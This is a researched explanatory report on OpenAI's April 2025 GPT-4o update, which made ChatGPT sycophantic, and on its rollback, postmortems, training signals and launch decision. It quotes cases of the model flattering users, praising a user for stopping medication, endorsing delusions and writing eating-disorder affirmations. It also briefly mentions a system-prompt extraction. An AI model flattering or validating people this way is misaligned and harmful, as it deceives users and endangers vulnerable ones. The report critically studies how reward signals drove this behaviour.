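# OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and its public postmortems

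## What happened between 24 April and 2 May 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot flatter people and agree with them so readily that many users found it ridiculous and some found it dangerous. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and ran to a few hundred words. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, appeared on 2 May and discussed how the company trains and tests its models.

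Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them instead of what is accurate or good for them. The journalist Sharon Goldman (2025) describes in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* how she asked ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline. It called her material "amazing" and "a game-changer" and complimented her instincts. She enjoyed this until she began to wonder whether the chatbot would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

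Researchers measure different things when they study sycophancy. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), some studies have counted agreement with false claims, and others endorsement of a user's conduct in a personal quarrel, support for a user's existing politics, or failure to question how a user framed a request for advice. The April update's behaviour spanned these categories. In its second post, OpenAI wrote that the model had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

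GPT-4o's flattery broke OpenAI's own rules. According to the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*). When a user asks for criticism, the assistant should be a "firm sounding board" rather than dole out praise.

### How OpenAI updates a chatbot

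ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time. OpenAI starts with a base model, which has learned from a very large body of writing to predict the next fragment but has not been trained as an assistant. The company then fine-tunes this model on sample answers, written by people or by existing models, so that it learns to produce similar replies. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI has the model write responses to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

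The scores come from several sources, which OpenAI calls reward signals. Different signals reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. OpenAI also has to decide how much each signal counts, which matters as much as the choice of signals. In an invented example with two signals, accuracy and user approval, a frank critique of a bad poem scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a gushing reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy makes up three quarters of the total, the critique wins by 0.775 to 0.675. If the two signals count equally, the gushing reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards gushing even if nobody intended that.

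Between GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 and the second post, OpenAI released five major updates aimed at the model's personality and helpfulness. For each, staff typically tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one candidate model.

A candidate must then pass OpenAI's checks. Before any user sees it, offline evaluations test it on fixed sets of prompts in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. Safety evaluations look mostly for help the model might give a malicious user, and a bad result there is enough by itself to stop a release. Experienced staff also talk to the model and judge how it behaves, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns with those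 of people on the old version.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, described how OpenAI selected the April candidate. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them to the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, which staff came to call HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI chose HH, although some of its own testers had misgivings.

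A system prompt is a block of text that the company places ahead of each conversation, normally out of the user's sight, to tell the model how to behave. Staff can rewrite it without retraining the model, so it is the quickest tool available when a released model misbehaves. Unlike training, however, it does not change the model itself, which limits what it can fix. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive whose comments appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), suggested that once fine-tuning has made a model sycophantic, the habit is stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and no one can simply switch it off.

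### The release and the complaints

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. In its release notes for that Friday, OpenAI listed better handling of saved memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds", which were meant to make the model more proactive and better at steering conversations towards productive outcomes. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced on X the same day that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality" (reproduced in Neowin, 2025). OpenAI gave no benchmark scores for the changes, saying that such improvements are hard to quantify.

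Altman first answered a complaint on the same day. According to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025), a user on X wrote that the model had lately felt like a yes-man, and Altman agreed and said he would fix it. He also conceded that it "glazes too much" ("glazing" is slang for excessive flattery). Over the weekend, users posted many screenshots on X and the discussion site Reddit.

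Many of these were comic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The developer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit post about a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick", which ChatGPT called genius. Another user, deliberately misspelling words, asked what IQ the chatbot would infer from their conversations. The Star quoted its answer as somewhere between 130 and 145, higher than at least roughly 98 per cent of people.

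Other examples were more serious. CNN (2025) reported that when a user wrote of having stopped taking medication and begun a "spiritual awakening journey", ChatGPT replied "I am so proud of you" and promised to honour the journey. Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, traced the account to Reddit and noted that OpenAI declined to comment on the case. VentureBeat (2025) printed a separate exchange in which the user behind an X account that often criticises AI claimed to have given up medication and left a family that was sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT praised the user's strength and courage. In a third case, which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025) credits to Bloomberg, someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations praising hunger pangs and dizziness, and the chatbot wrote them.

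These are anecdotes, and several of the people behind them had set out to provoke the model. Del Valle reported in *New ChatGPT 'glazes too much,' says Sam Altman* that an editor at The Verge got a more measured reply to the radio-signals message. The journalist whose article The Star carried also got milder praise than the screenshots suggested, though OpenAI may already have changed the model by then. A chatbot can answer the same message differently in different conversations, so failing to reproduce a reply does not show that the screenshot was false. Even genuine screenshots do not show how common such replies were, and OpenAI published no figure for that in either post. But it did not contest the general pattern, and in the first post it called the update "overly flattering or agreeable".

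OpenAI said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and GPT-4o was the default model, so even a small rate of bad answers would have reached many people.

### The withdrawal and the two posts

On Sunday 27 April, Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he said parts of it were very good. He promised that fixes would come that day and during the week. By then, OpenAI had spent two days monitoring early usage and user feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the company decided that Sunday to abandon HH.

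Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design there, described this on X as a first fix and said that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Goldman reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the text before and after the change. In his version, OpenAI had first instructed the model to try to match the user's "vibe", then changed the prompt to instruct it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison noted that, as of 30 April, OpenAI had not confirmed that the fix included dropping the line about vibes, though he chose to believe it did.

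The full rollback began on Monday 28 April, while the teams that work on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room at OpenAI's headquarters to find out what had gone wrong. It took about 24 hours, which OpenAI attributed to the need to keep the service stable. On Tuesday 29 April, Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that the company hoped to finish it for paying users later that day.

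Reports differ on which version of GPT-4o OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a version from November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries name one from late March 2025, which staff called GG. OpenAI's second post refers only to "the previous GPT‑4o version", but the company's release notes list a GPT-4o update on 27 March and no others between then and the 25 April update, so the March version is much more likely.

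VentureBeat reported that OpenAI published the first post late on the Tuesday night, which is probably why some articles date it to 30 April. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised changes to training, more user testing before release, and more user control over the chatbot's personality. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) called the post a postmortem, a term from software engineering for a document that a company writes after a service breaks down. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, its root causes, and the follow-up meant to stop it happening again.

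The first post fell well short of that standard. OpenAI explained little about how the fault arose and nothing about how the update had passed its tests, and Willison called the post "relatively thin". The second post, on Friday 2 May, came much closer. In it, OpenAI described the stages of training and testing, gave the sequence of events from rollout to rollback, offered an early view of the causes, admitted that the decision to launch had been wrong, and listed changes to its process. Willison compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage, though here the fault was in a model's personality. OpenAI also admitted that it had communicated badly. It had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it had not "proactively" announced it, and its release notes had included too little detail. Yet Altman had advertised the new personality to his followers in a post on 25 April, without saying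 what was new about it.

People who accepted this sequence of events still disagreed about what kind of failure it was. OpenAI described a training mistake that it had found and reversed. Before either post appeared, VentureBeat quoted Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for about three days in November 2023, as saying that the behaviour was not a mistake by OpenAI but "the inevitable result" of shaping models' personalities with A/B tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported that OpenAI had put usage figures ahead of warnings from staff, which pointed to a failure of judgement as well as of technique. The difference matters because withdrawing HH and adjusting the reward signals might fix a training mistake but would not change a habit of choosing models by how much people like and use them.

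OpenAI had investigated its own model, chosen the remedy and written the account of both, and under its plan it would also decide whether the remedy had worked. Outsiders could see how the chatbot behaved, but to learn about the training data, the test results and the discussion before launch, they depended on what the company published or its employees told reporters. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode pointed to areas that might need further scrutiny or oversight. That would mean checks by someone OpenAI does not control, such as a regulator, a court or an independent auditor. OpenAI's second post was unusually detailed, and people could use it either to argue that such checks are unnecessary or as a starting point for them.

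## OpenAI's account: a training error, reversed and explained

OpenAI's position is that it made a technical mistake in good faith. Its engineers combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement, the combination made GPT-4o sycophantic, and its tests did not detect this. When users complained, OpenAI withdrew the model within days and publicly explained how the fault arose. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, summarised this position on Lenny's Podcast in August 2025. He said that when a model behaves badly, it helps to ask whether that was a bug or by design, and to OpenAI the sycophancy was a bug.

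### Two explanations, three days apart

In its first post, OpenAI attributed the problem to one error: it had given too much weight to short-term feedback when adjusting the model's default personality to feel "more intuitive and effective". It said it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, someone may enjoy a compliment in one conversation but be worse off after a month of compliments.

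OpenAI also treated the problem as partly a matter of taste. It wrote that no single default personality can suit everyone, so it would let users choose among several and give feedback that changed the chatbot's behaviour in real time. It also said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and build more "guardrails" for honesty. It would let more people test models before release and expand its evaluations. It was also exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into the chatbot's default behaviour.

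A few hours after the rollback, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, took questions on Reddit. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), she said the company had not intended the flattery, which can emerge when a team trying to make a model more pleasant to use relies too heavily on signals such as thumbs-up ratings. "We didn't bake in enough nuance," she said. She mentioned an earlier overcorrection, in which efforts to stop models inventing facts had made them hedge compulsively.

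The second post gave several causes instead of one. OpenAI had built the update from changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others", and each had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. The company's "early assessment" was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. It described only one change in any detail, a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the new signal had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly.

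Memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations, had a smaller part in this account. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about how companies train language models, explained why such an effect would be hard to catch. Stored facts and instructions give each user a slightly different assistant, so OpenAI would have to invent test personas covering the whole range of normal use, which he considered almost impossible.

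The two posts are compatible, since a thumbs-up is very short-term feedback, but they point to different remedies. The first, read alone, might suggest that OpenAI needed better feedback from users. The second suggests that a team also has to test its changes in combination, because new signals can weaken an existing safeguard even if nobody changes the safeguard.

OpenAI described its use of thumbs ratings differently in the two posts. In the first, it described learning from them as part of its ordinary method, while in the second it said the April update had introduced a signal based on them. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first time the company had used the ratings this way, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI may have used them less directly before, but it did not explain the discrepancy.

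In the second post, OpenAI wrote cautiously that the changes "may have played a part" and that the ratings were "likely" amplifying the effect. It did not identify the primary reward signal, say how much weight each signal carried, or publish scores from before and after the changes. Two months later, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, gave the same explanation in simpler terms on the company's podcast, in the episode *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025). He said that OpenAI trains the model to answer in ways that earn more thumbs-ups, and that the model can become sycophantic if the company balances this badly. He granted that this "may be obvious in retrospect".

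### How the update passed review

None of OpenAI's checks stopped the update. OpenAI said its offline evaluations "generally looked good", especially those testing behaviour. It uses these scores as a proxy for how useful a model will be. It later concluded that the tests had not been "broad or deep enough" to catch sycophancy.

Hands-on testing came closer to catching the problem. Some of the testers, who know the Model Spec well, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" but had not required testers to look for it.

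The safety evaluations could have stopped the launch, but they tested mostly for misuse. OpenAI also checked how its models answered questions on subjects such as suicide and health. It used its tests for deception and hallucination (the invention of facts) more to track progress than to block releases. For its most advanced models, it adds checks on whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI did not report how the April update had done on any of these. Tests for misuse would have had little to catch anyway, because a lonely or overexcited person who asks for advice is not trying to misuse the model.

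OpenAI attributed this gap to a change in how people used ChatGPT. It wrote that even a year earlier it had not seen people turn to ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" as much, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Turley told Lenny's Podcast that he had always thought of ChatGPT as a productivity tool and had only realised a few months earlier that this was changing. If so, OpenAI had based its safety tests on an outdated idea of what many users did with ChatGPT.

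The last stage was an A/B test, in which the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI later wrote that these tests "didn't have the right signals" to reveal sycophancy. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that please them, including flattering ones, so sycophancy could count as a success in the test. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings to train the model, which made them a poor independent check on the result.

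OpenAI did not have a test that specifically tracked sycophancy at any stage. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot and mirroring (the model reflecting users back at themselves), but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

Before the launch, the update had scored well and trial users had responded positively, but some expert testers were uneasy. By its own account, OpenAI considered whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later wrote that this was "the wrong call", that the testers had picked up on a blind spot in its other measurements, and that it "should've paid closer attention".

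Lambert made the decision easier to understand. He estimated that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before a release, and the new model would have looked better on most of them. He wrote that slightly odd models are common and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one. He gave the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which many programmers still thought worse than its predecessor. AI researchers make their careers by improving measurable scores, so overruling the scores on a hunch goes against their training. Lambert did not think these reasons justified the decision. He thought OpenAI had got "too deep in the data" and had made its training more complicated faster than it had improved the accompanying tests.

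### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI set out six process changes under separate headings in the second post and made further commitments elsewhere in it. Separated into individual promises, they come to eleven. OpenAI undertook to:

1. Approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch, "weighing both quantitative and qualitative signals".
2. Change its safety review so as to "formally consider behavior issues", including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, "as blocking concerns".
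3. Block launches on the basis of proxy measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".
4. Introduce "in some cases" an additional opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users give direct feedback before launch.
5. Value spot checks and interactive testing more in the final decision, before making a model available to any users.
6. Improve its offline evaluations and A/B experiments, and do so "quickly".
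7. Integrate sycophancy evaluations into its deployment process.
8. Better evaluate whether models follow its principles for their behaviour, including in areas its tests did not yet cover.
9. "Proactively communicate" about updates to the models in ChatGPT, whether or not it considers them subtle.
10. Include "an explanation of known limitations" when it announces incremental updates, as it does for major launches.
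11. Make the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice "a more meaningful part of our safety work".

These vary in firmness. OpenAI used the word "commit" only for the third, while it said it "plan[ned] on introducing" the alpha phase. Near the end of the post, it restated the ninth more weakly, saying it would "try to communicate even subtle changes" that could meaningfully affect how people interact with ChatGPT. It attached no dates or thresholds to any of the eleven and did not say who would decide that a model's personality was bad enough to stop a launch. Anyone can check the promises about notice and known limitations by reading the release notes, but a blocked launch leaves no public trace unless OpenAI discloses it.

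Franzen (2025), in *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o*, called the promise to block launches on qualitative signals the most important commitment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed each commitment in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* (2025). He first complained that he saw no specific commitment not to make the same wrong call again, then accepted that the blocking rule gave the expert testers at least a form of veto. He wanted a stronger veto, under which a collective objection from the testers would stop a launch until someone persuaded them. He also warned that an alpha phase is for many purposes a release, so a model should be fit for release before its alpha phase begins.

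OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward signal, and Mowshowitz thought this left the underlying problem in place. OpenAI also did not repeat the first post's pledge to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, though it returned to the subject in August. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI summed up the episode in one paragraph, saying it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, but it did not describe how its use of feedback had changed.

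### Why some readers believed it

The first post had not impressed Willison, but he was "delighted" with the second, which described in detail how OpenAI builds and tests its models. He called the new precautions "sensible" and thought the promise of proper release notes was the most significant. OpenAI's disclosures also let him identify what he saw as its biggest miss, which was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule its own testers.

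Lambert also defended OpenAI's motives. Many well-respected people in his circles believed the company had made the model flattering on purpose and retreated only because of the reaction. He thought they were attributing to malice "what was a simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error". He found the technical explanation plausible because OpenAI seemed to have trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs ratings, and reinforcement learning with several rewards tends to optimise whichever is easiest to raise. He also reported that, in his conversations with leading people who train model behaviour at various AI companies, user retention was not "remotely on their radar". They had more immediate problems, such as stopping models from refusing too much or too little on sensitive topics.

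That testimony is useful but limited, because Lambert did not name his sources and described them as people who train models. Someone can train a model without thinking about user retention, then hand several versions to colleagues who choose among them partly for retention. Another reason staff might have missed the problem innocently, Lambert suggested, is that many people at the leading companies use carefully written prompts or special versions of the models, so they rarely experience the chatbot as an ordinary user does.

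OpenAI also argued about its motives from how it earns money. A social network that sells advertising profits from each extra minute its users spend on it. Turley argued on both podcasts that ChatGPT is different because people subscribe if it solves their problems, and a better product often solves them in less time. In its August post, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It acknowledged that it does track whether they return "daily, weekly, or monthly", which it regards as a sign of usefulness. That weakens the argument somewhat, since people may return every day for help or for flattery, and a count of returning users doesn't show which.

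### The case for explaining failures voluntarily

The case for OpenAI's conduct begins with how quickly it responded. On the company's podcast, Turley said that OpenAI used to release models the way manufacturers release hardware, rarely and needing to get each launch right. ChatGPT had since become more like software, which a company updates often and rolls back when something fails. Chen called this letting the models "have contact with the world" and thought nothing could replace the feedback it brings. The approach is defensible only if the company notices problems, withdraws faulty updates and learns from its mistakes. After the April update, OpenAI introduced a stopgap within two days of finishing the rollout and published a detailed explanation within a week. An outside investigation would very likely have taken longer.

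Chen added that only "a small fraction of our power users" had flagged the problem and that many ordinary users had not noticed it. He took this as a sign that OpenAI had caught the fault early. This is weak evidence, because the people most affected by flattery have the least reason to complain about it. A rollback also cannot undo what someone has already done on the model's advice.

This faith in quick correction is in tension with the promises in the second post. Extra approvals, an alpha phase and a larger role for hands-on testing all take time, and they slow good updates along with bad ones. A reader who shared Chen's outlook might wonder whether a fault that OpenAI removed within days justified so much new procedure. OpenAI planned to test more before launch and still rely on real-world use to reveal subtler problems, since "our evals won't catch everything".

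A detailed account can also help people outside the company. Lambert predicted that people would cite the second post as one of the best summaries of how companies decide to release models, and he saw it as a starting point for more openness across the industry. He considered the description of the tests standard practice and was more interested in the hints about training. Any developer that trains on user ratings can look for the same weakness in its own models. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) opened with the lesson that companies should test for behavioural quirks as they would for any safety risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whose reaction Mowshowitz reproduced, hoped the company would now write tests for every goal in the Model Spec. Lambert thought the Model Spec also helped because its published rule against sycophancy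 let outsiders call the April behaviour a failure by OpenAI's own standard.

OpenAI's admissions are the most persuasive part of its account. It disclosed that it had no launch test for sycophancy, which its own rules forbid, and that it had gone ahead despite its experts' unease. A company trying only to protect its reputation would be unlikely to volunteer either fact. Adler respected OpenAI's decision to state the lack of tests plainly. Ryan Lowe, another former employee, had criticised the company over the episode but was glad it had shared more, although he thought any use of thumbs-up data was risky. Mowshowitz said he would not be "especially kind" and called the failure "a five-alarm fire", but he thanked OpenAI for publishing and considered the information far better than nothing.

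OpenAI published its postmortems voluntarily, though the problem was already drawing press attention. Altman had promised on 27 April, before the rollback began, to "share our learnings" at some point, 9to5Mac reported. By the time the first post appeared, several journalists looking to write about the problem had contacted Willison, who found the post's appearance on OpenAI's news site more notable than its contents. Because disclosure was voluntary, the company could choose what to reveal. John Pressman, another commentator whom Mowshowitz quoted, thought the second post too thin to show whether OpenAI had made an ordinary deployment mistake or had a far more serious problem. In its July brief, Georgetown Law listed open questions, including who had authorised the release, what score a model needed to pass, and what testing had confirmed that the fixes worked. At that point OpenAI had published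 no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

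## The critics' account: usage figures outweighed warnings

Many critics roughly accept OpenAI's account of how the training went wrong, but they think the main failure was the decision to launch. Any company that trains many versions of a model will produce some bad ones, and it tests them to keep the bad ones from the public. One of OpenAI's tests worked in April 2025, when some of the staff who judge how a model behaves thought something was wrong with this one, but the company released it anyway. To the critics, calling this a training error draws attention away from the managers who made that choice and the incentives they faced.

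OpenAI itself disclosed the choice to overrule a warning, and Willison identified it as the biggest miss from the second post alone. But OpenAI described the choice under the heading "Why did we not catch this in our review process?", and later wrote that it had "still missed this important issue" even with safeguards that included expert reviews. Better tests alone would not prevent OpenAI from overruling a warning, which is a different failure from never receiving one.

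Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had objected to the launch before either post appeared. He told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had "trained and deployed" a model whose goals differed so clearly from those the company wanted. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), a commentary on a statistics blog, called OpenAI's thinking "kind of naive" and argued that safety concerns are hard to separate from a model's behaviour in general. OpenAI had separated them in practice by letting a bad safety score, but not a tester's worry about personality, stop a launch.

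### How OpenAI came to launch HH

The New York Times investigation of November 2025 gives the fullest account of the launch decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed 40-odd current and former OpenAI employees, including executives, safety engineers and researchers. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The claims that matter most here come from far fewer people. Four employees described HH's effect on how often users returned, three described the staff discussion of sycophancy, and one member of the team that tested HH reported the team's verdict that it "felt off".

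The reporters trace OpenAI's interest in usage to early 2023, when the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told them that this was controversial at the time. Until then, OpenAI had cared about whether a research demonstration impressed people, and some colleagues asked why usage should matter. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

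HH stood out in the A/B tests, partly on that measure. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave it a vibe check and found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. According to the three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. "But when decision time came, performance metrics won out over vibes," Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote.

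The reporters did not say who made the final decision or whether that person had seen the Slack channel. Turley oversaw the update, but nothing in their account shows that he personally overruled the team. They also quoted no one saying that managers chose HH because it brought users back. The performance metrics also included users' preference for its answers, and HH had already scored well for intelligence and safety. The reporting therefore supports the claim that OpenAI put favourable numbers, including usage figures, ahead of a warning from its own experts, but it doesn't establish the stronger charge that OpenAI knowingly released a sycophantic model to increase usage. The employees were also looking back on a launch that had become notorious, which can make vague unease sound more definite than it was.

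### The second post beside the Times's reporting

The two accounts agree that OpenAI let good test results outweigh its testers' unease.

The two accounts come closest to contradicting each other on what staff had noticed. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". If the Model Behavior team had opened a channel about HH's sycophancy before the launch, then someone had named the problem, and OpenAI's statement is true only on a narrow reading. OpenAI may have meant that no tester put the word in a formal report. Testers may have complained about gushing language, which the company then classed as a concern about "tone and style". Or the channel may have covered sycophancy in GPT-4o generally, which OpenAI acknowledged having discussed "for a while". Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the channel before the decision in their narrative,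 but they don't date it or quote from it.

So the statement may be literally defensible, but it would leave most readers believing that nobody had identified the problem before launch. If the three employees are right, that belief is false. This matters for judging the decision, which OpenAI explained partly by calling the testers' concerns subjective. A warning that a model breaks a written rule in the Model Spec is harder to dismiss as subjective than a feeling that the model is slightly off.

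OpenAI's second post never mentioned that HH had done well on return rates. It attributed the launch to "positive signals from the users who tried out the model", which a reader would naturally take to mean that people liked the answers. Elsewhere it listed "usage patterns" among the things OpenAI measures in A/B tests, a phrase broad enough to include how often people come back. Nothing in the post contradicts the four employees' account, but the omitted result would have raised the most awkward question about OpenAI's motives.

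OpenAI also left out some earlier warnings. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received several puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, or was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few deputies to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that this had put the behaviour "on our radar". The emails concerned versions before HH, so they were not warnings about HH specifically. But they gave senior people reason to watch for this kind of behaviour a month before OpenAI released a model that validated users even more readily.

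In 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI supplied a language model to Replika, an app on which people created chatbot friends, and many users fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". These accounts don't contradict OpenAI's remark that, even a year earlier, it had not seen people seek deeply personal advice from ChatGPT as much, because the remark was about how common such use had become. But it makes the risk sound newer than it was to people who had worked there.

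The remaining differences are easy to reconcile. The Times reported that OpenAI's teams traced the fault to giving too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked, a simpler version of the second post's explanation. OpenAI listed vibe checks before A/B tests, while the Times placed HH's vibe check after them, but OpenAI did not say it ran the tests strictly in the order listed. The Times also reported that OpenAI was already working on sycophancy evaluations when it launched HH. This is consistent with OpenAI's admission that its launch process included none, though it suggests that the gap came more from OpenAI's priorities than from ignorance of the problem. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

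### Who caught the fault

OpenAI conceded that it "didn't catch this before launch", but Chen, its chief research officer, presented the episode as a fault the company had caught early. That is true only in the sense that OpenAI acted soon after other people pointed the fault out. Altman agreed with a user's complaint on Friday 25 April, the day the rollout finished, whereas OpenAI wrote that the problem had become clear to it "by Sunday". ISPR's *Perils of presence*, a repost of Franzen's article, reports that the public critics included leading AI researchers and a former interim chief executive of OpenAI.

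Probably little in OpenAI's weekend monitoring other than the complaints could have alerted the company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Usage figures might even have reassured the company, since HH had done better on the same kind of figures in the A/B test.

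OpenAI deserves credit for acting on the complaints within days. But it could rely on complaints here because the flattery was crude enough for people to share as a joke. In their July 2025 brief for Georgetown Law, four former government technologists cited warnings from AI experts that models may learn more skilful sycophancy that is harder to detect. Complaints would be a much weaker safeguard against that.

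### Why critics look to incentives

Goldman, Willison and others had criticised a particular model or launch, but other critics argue that OpenAI's way of building ChatGPT makes such launches likely. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) reported Mowshowitz's charge that the company is "optimizing for engagement". The blogger Sean Goedecke called sycophancy a "dark pattern", meaning a product design that manipulates people into doing what serves the company. Some readers objected that AI companies had not intended the behaviour and that it had emerged from training, a defence Goedecke rejected. The objection is a reason to doubt that the manipulation was deliberate, but it is a weaker defence of a company that keeps choosing models by a measure that flattery can raise, especially once its staff have warned it.

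Some OpenAI staff had warned that overusing signals from user preferences could make the model unsafe, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article that the blogger Li quotes in part. The article describes a training method known inside OpenAI as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT would show users two answers and ask which they preferred, millions of times a day, and OpenAI distilled the results into a signal for training GPT-4o. Early versions trained heavily on this signal showed little improvement in internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked them. Engineers continued to rely on such signals in later updates despite the warning. The passages Li quotes do not link the warning to HH or identify who received it, but they suggest that the April update continued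 an established practice, whereas OpenAI's second post drew attention to one newly added signal.

Evidence from after the rollback also supports the critics' account, although it cannot show what managers were thinking in April. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all staff, according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that an accompanying memo's goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. According to The Decoder's summary of a separate report by The Information, engagement metrics were taking precedence in the later stages of training, and some employees had objected.

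OpenAI says it wants people to return for good reasons. Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, repeated to the Times OpenAI's August argument that returning users show ChatGPT is useful. That inference is reasonable for most products, since people tend to stop using a tool that doesn't help them. But if the four employees are right, people returned more often to HH, a version that OpenAI itself soon judged too bad to keep.

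OpenAI also had research that should have made it cautious about treating frequent use as a sign of benefit. In autumn 2024 its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, because lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a high return rate can partly reflect use by people who are doing badly.

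Mowshowitz explained why thumbs ratings and A/B tests might miss such people. Both favour whatever pleases the typical user, and he expected them to go wrong wherever the best result for the typical user differs from the best result on average. Suppose, as an invented example, that flattery benefits 99 users by one point each and harms the hundredth by 200. A company that counts approving users would see 99 successes and one failure, even though users lost about one point each on average.

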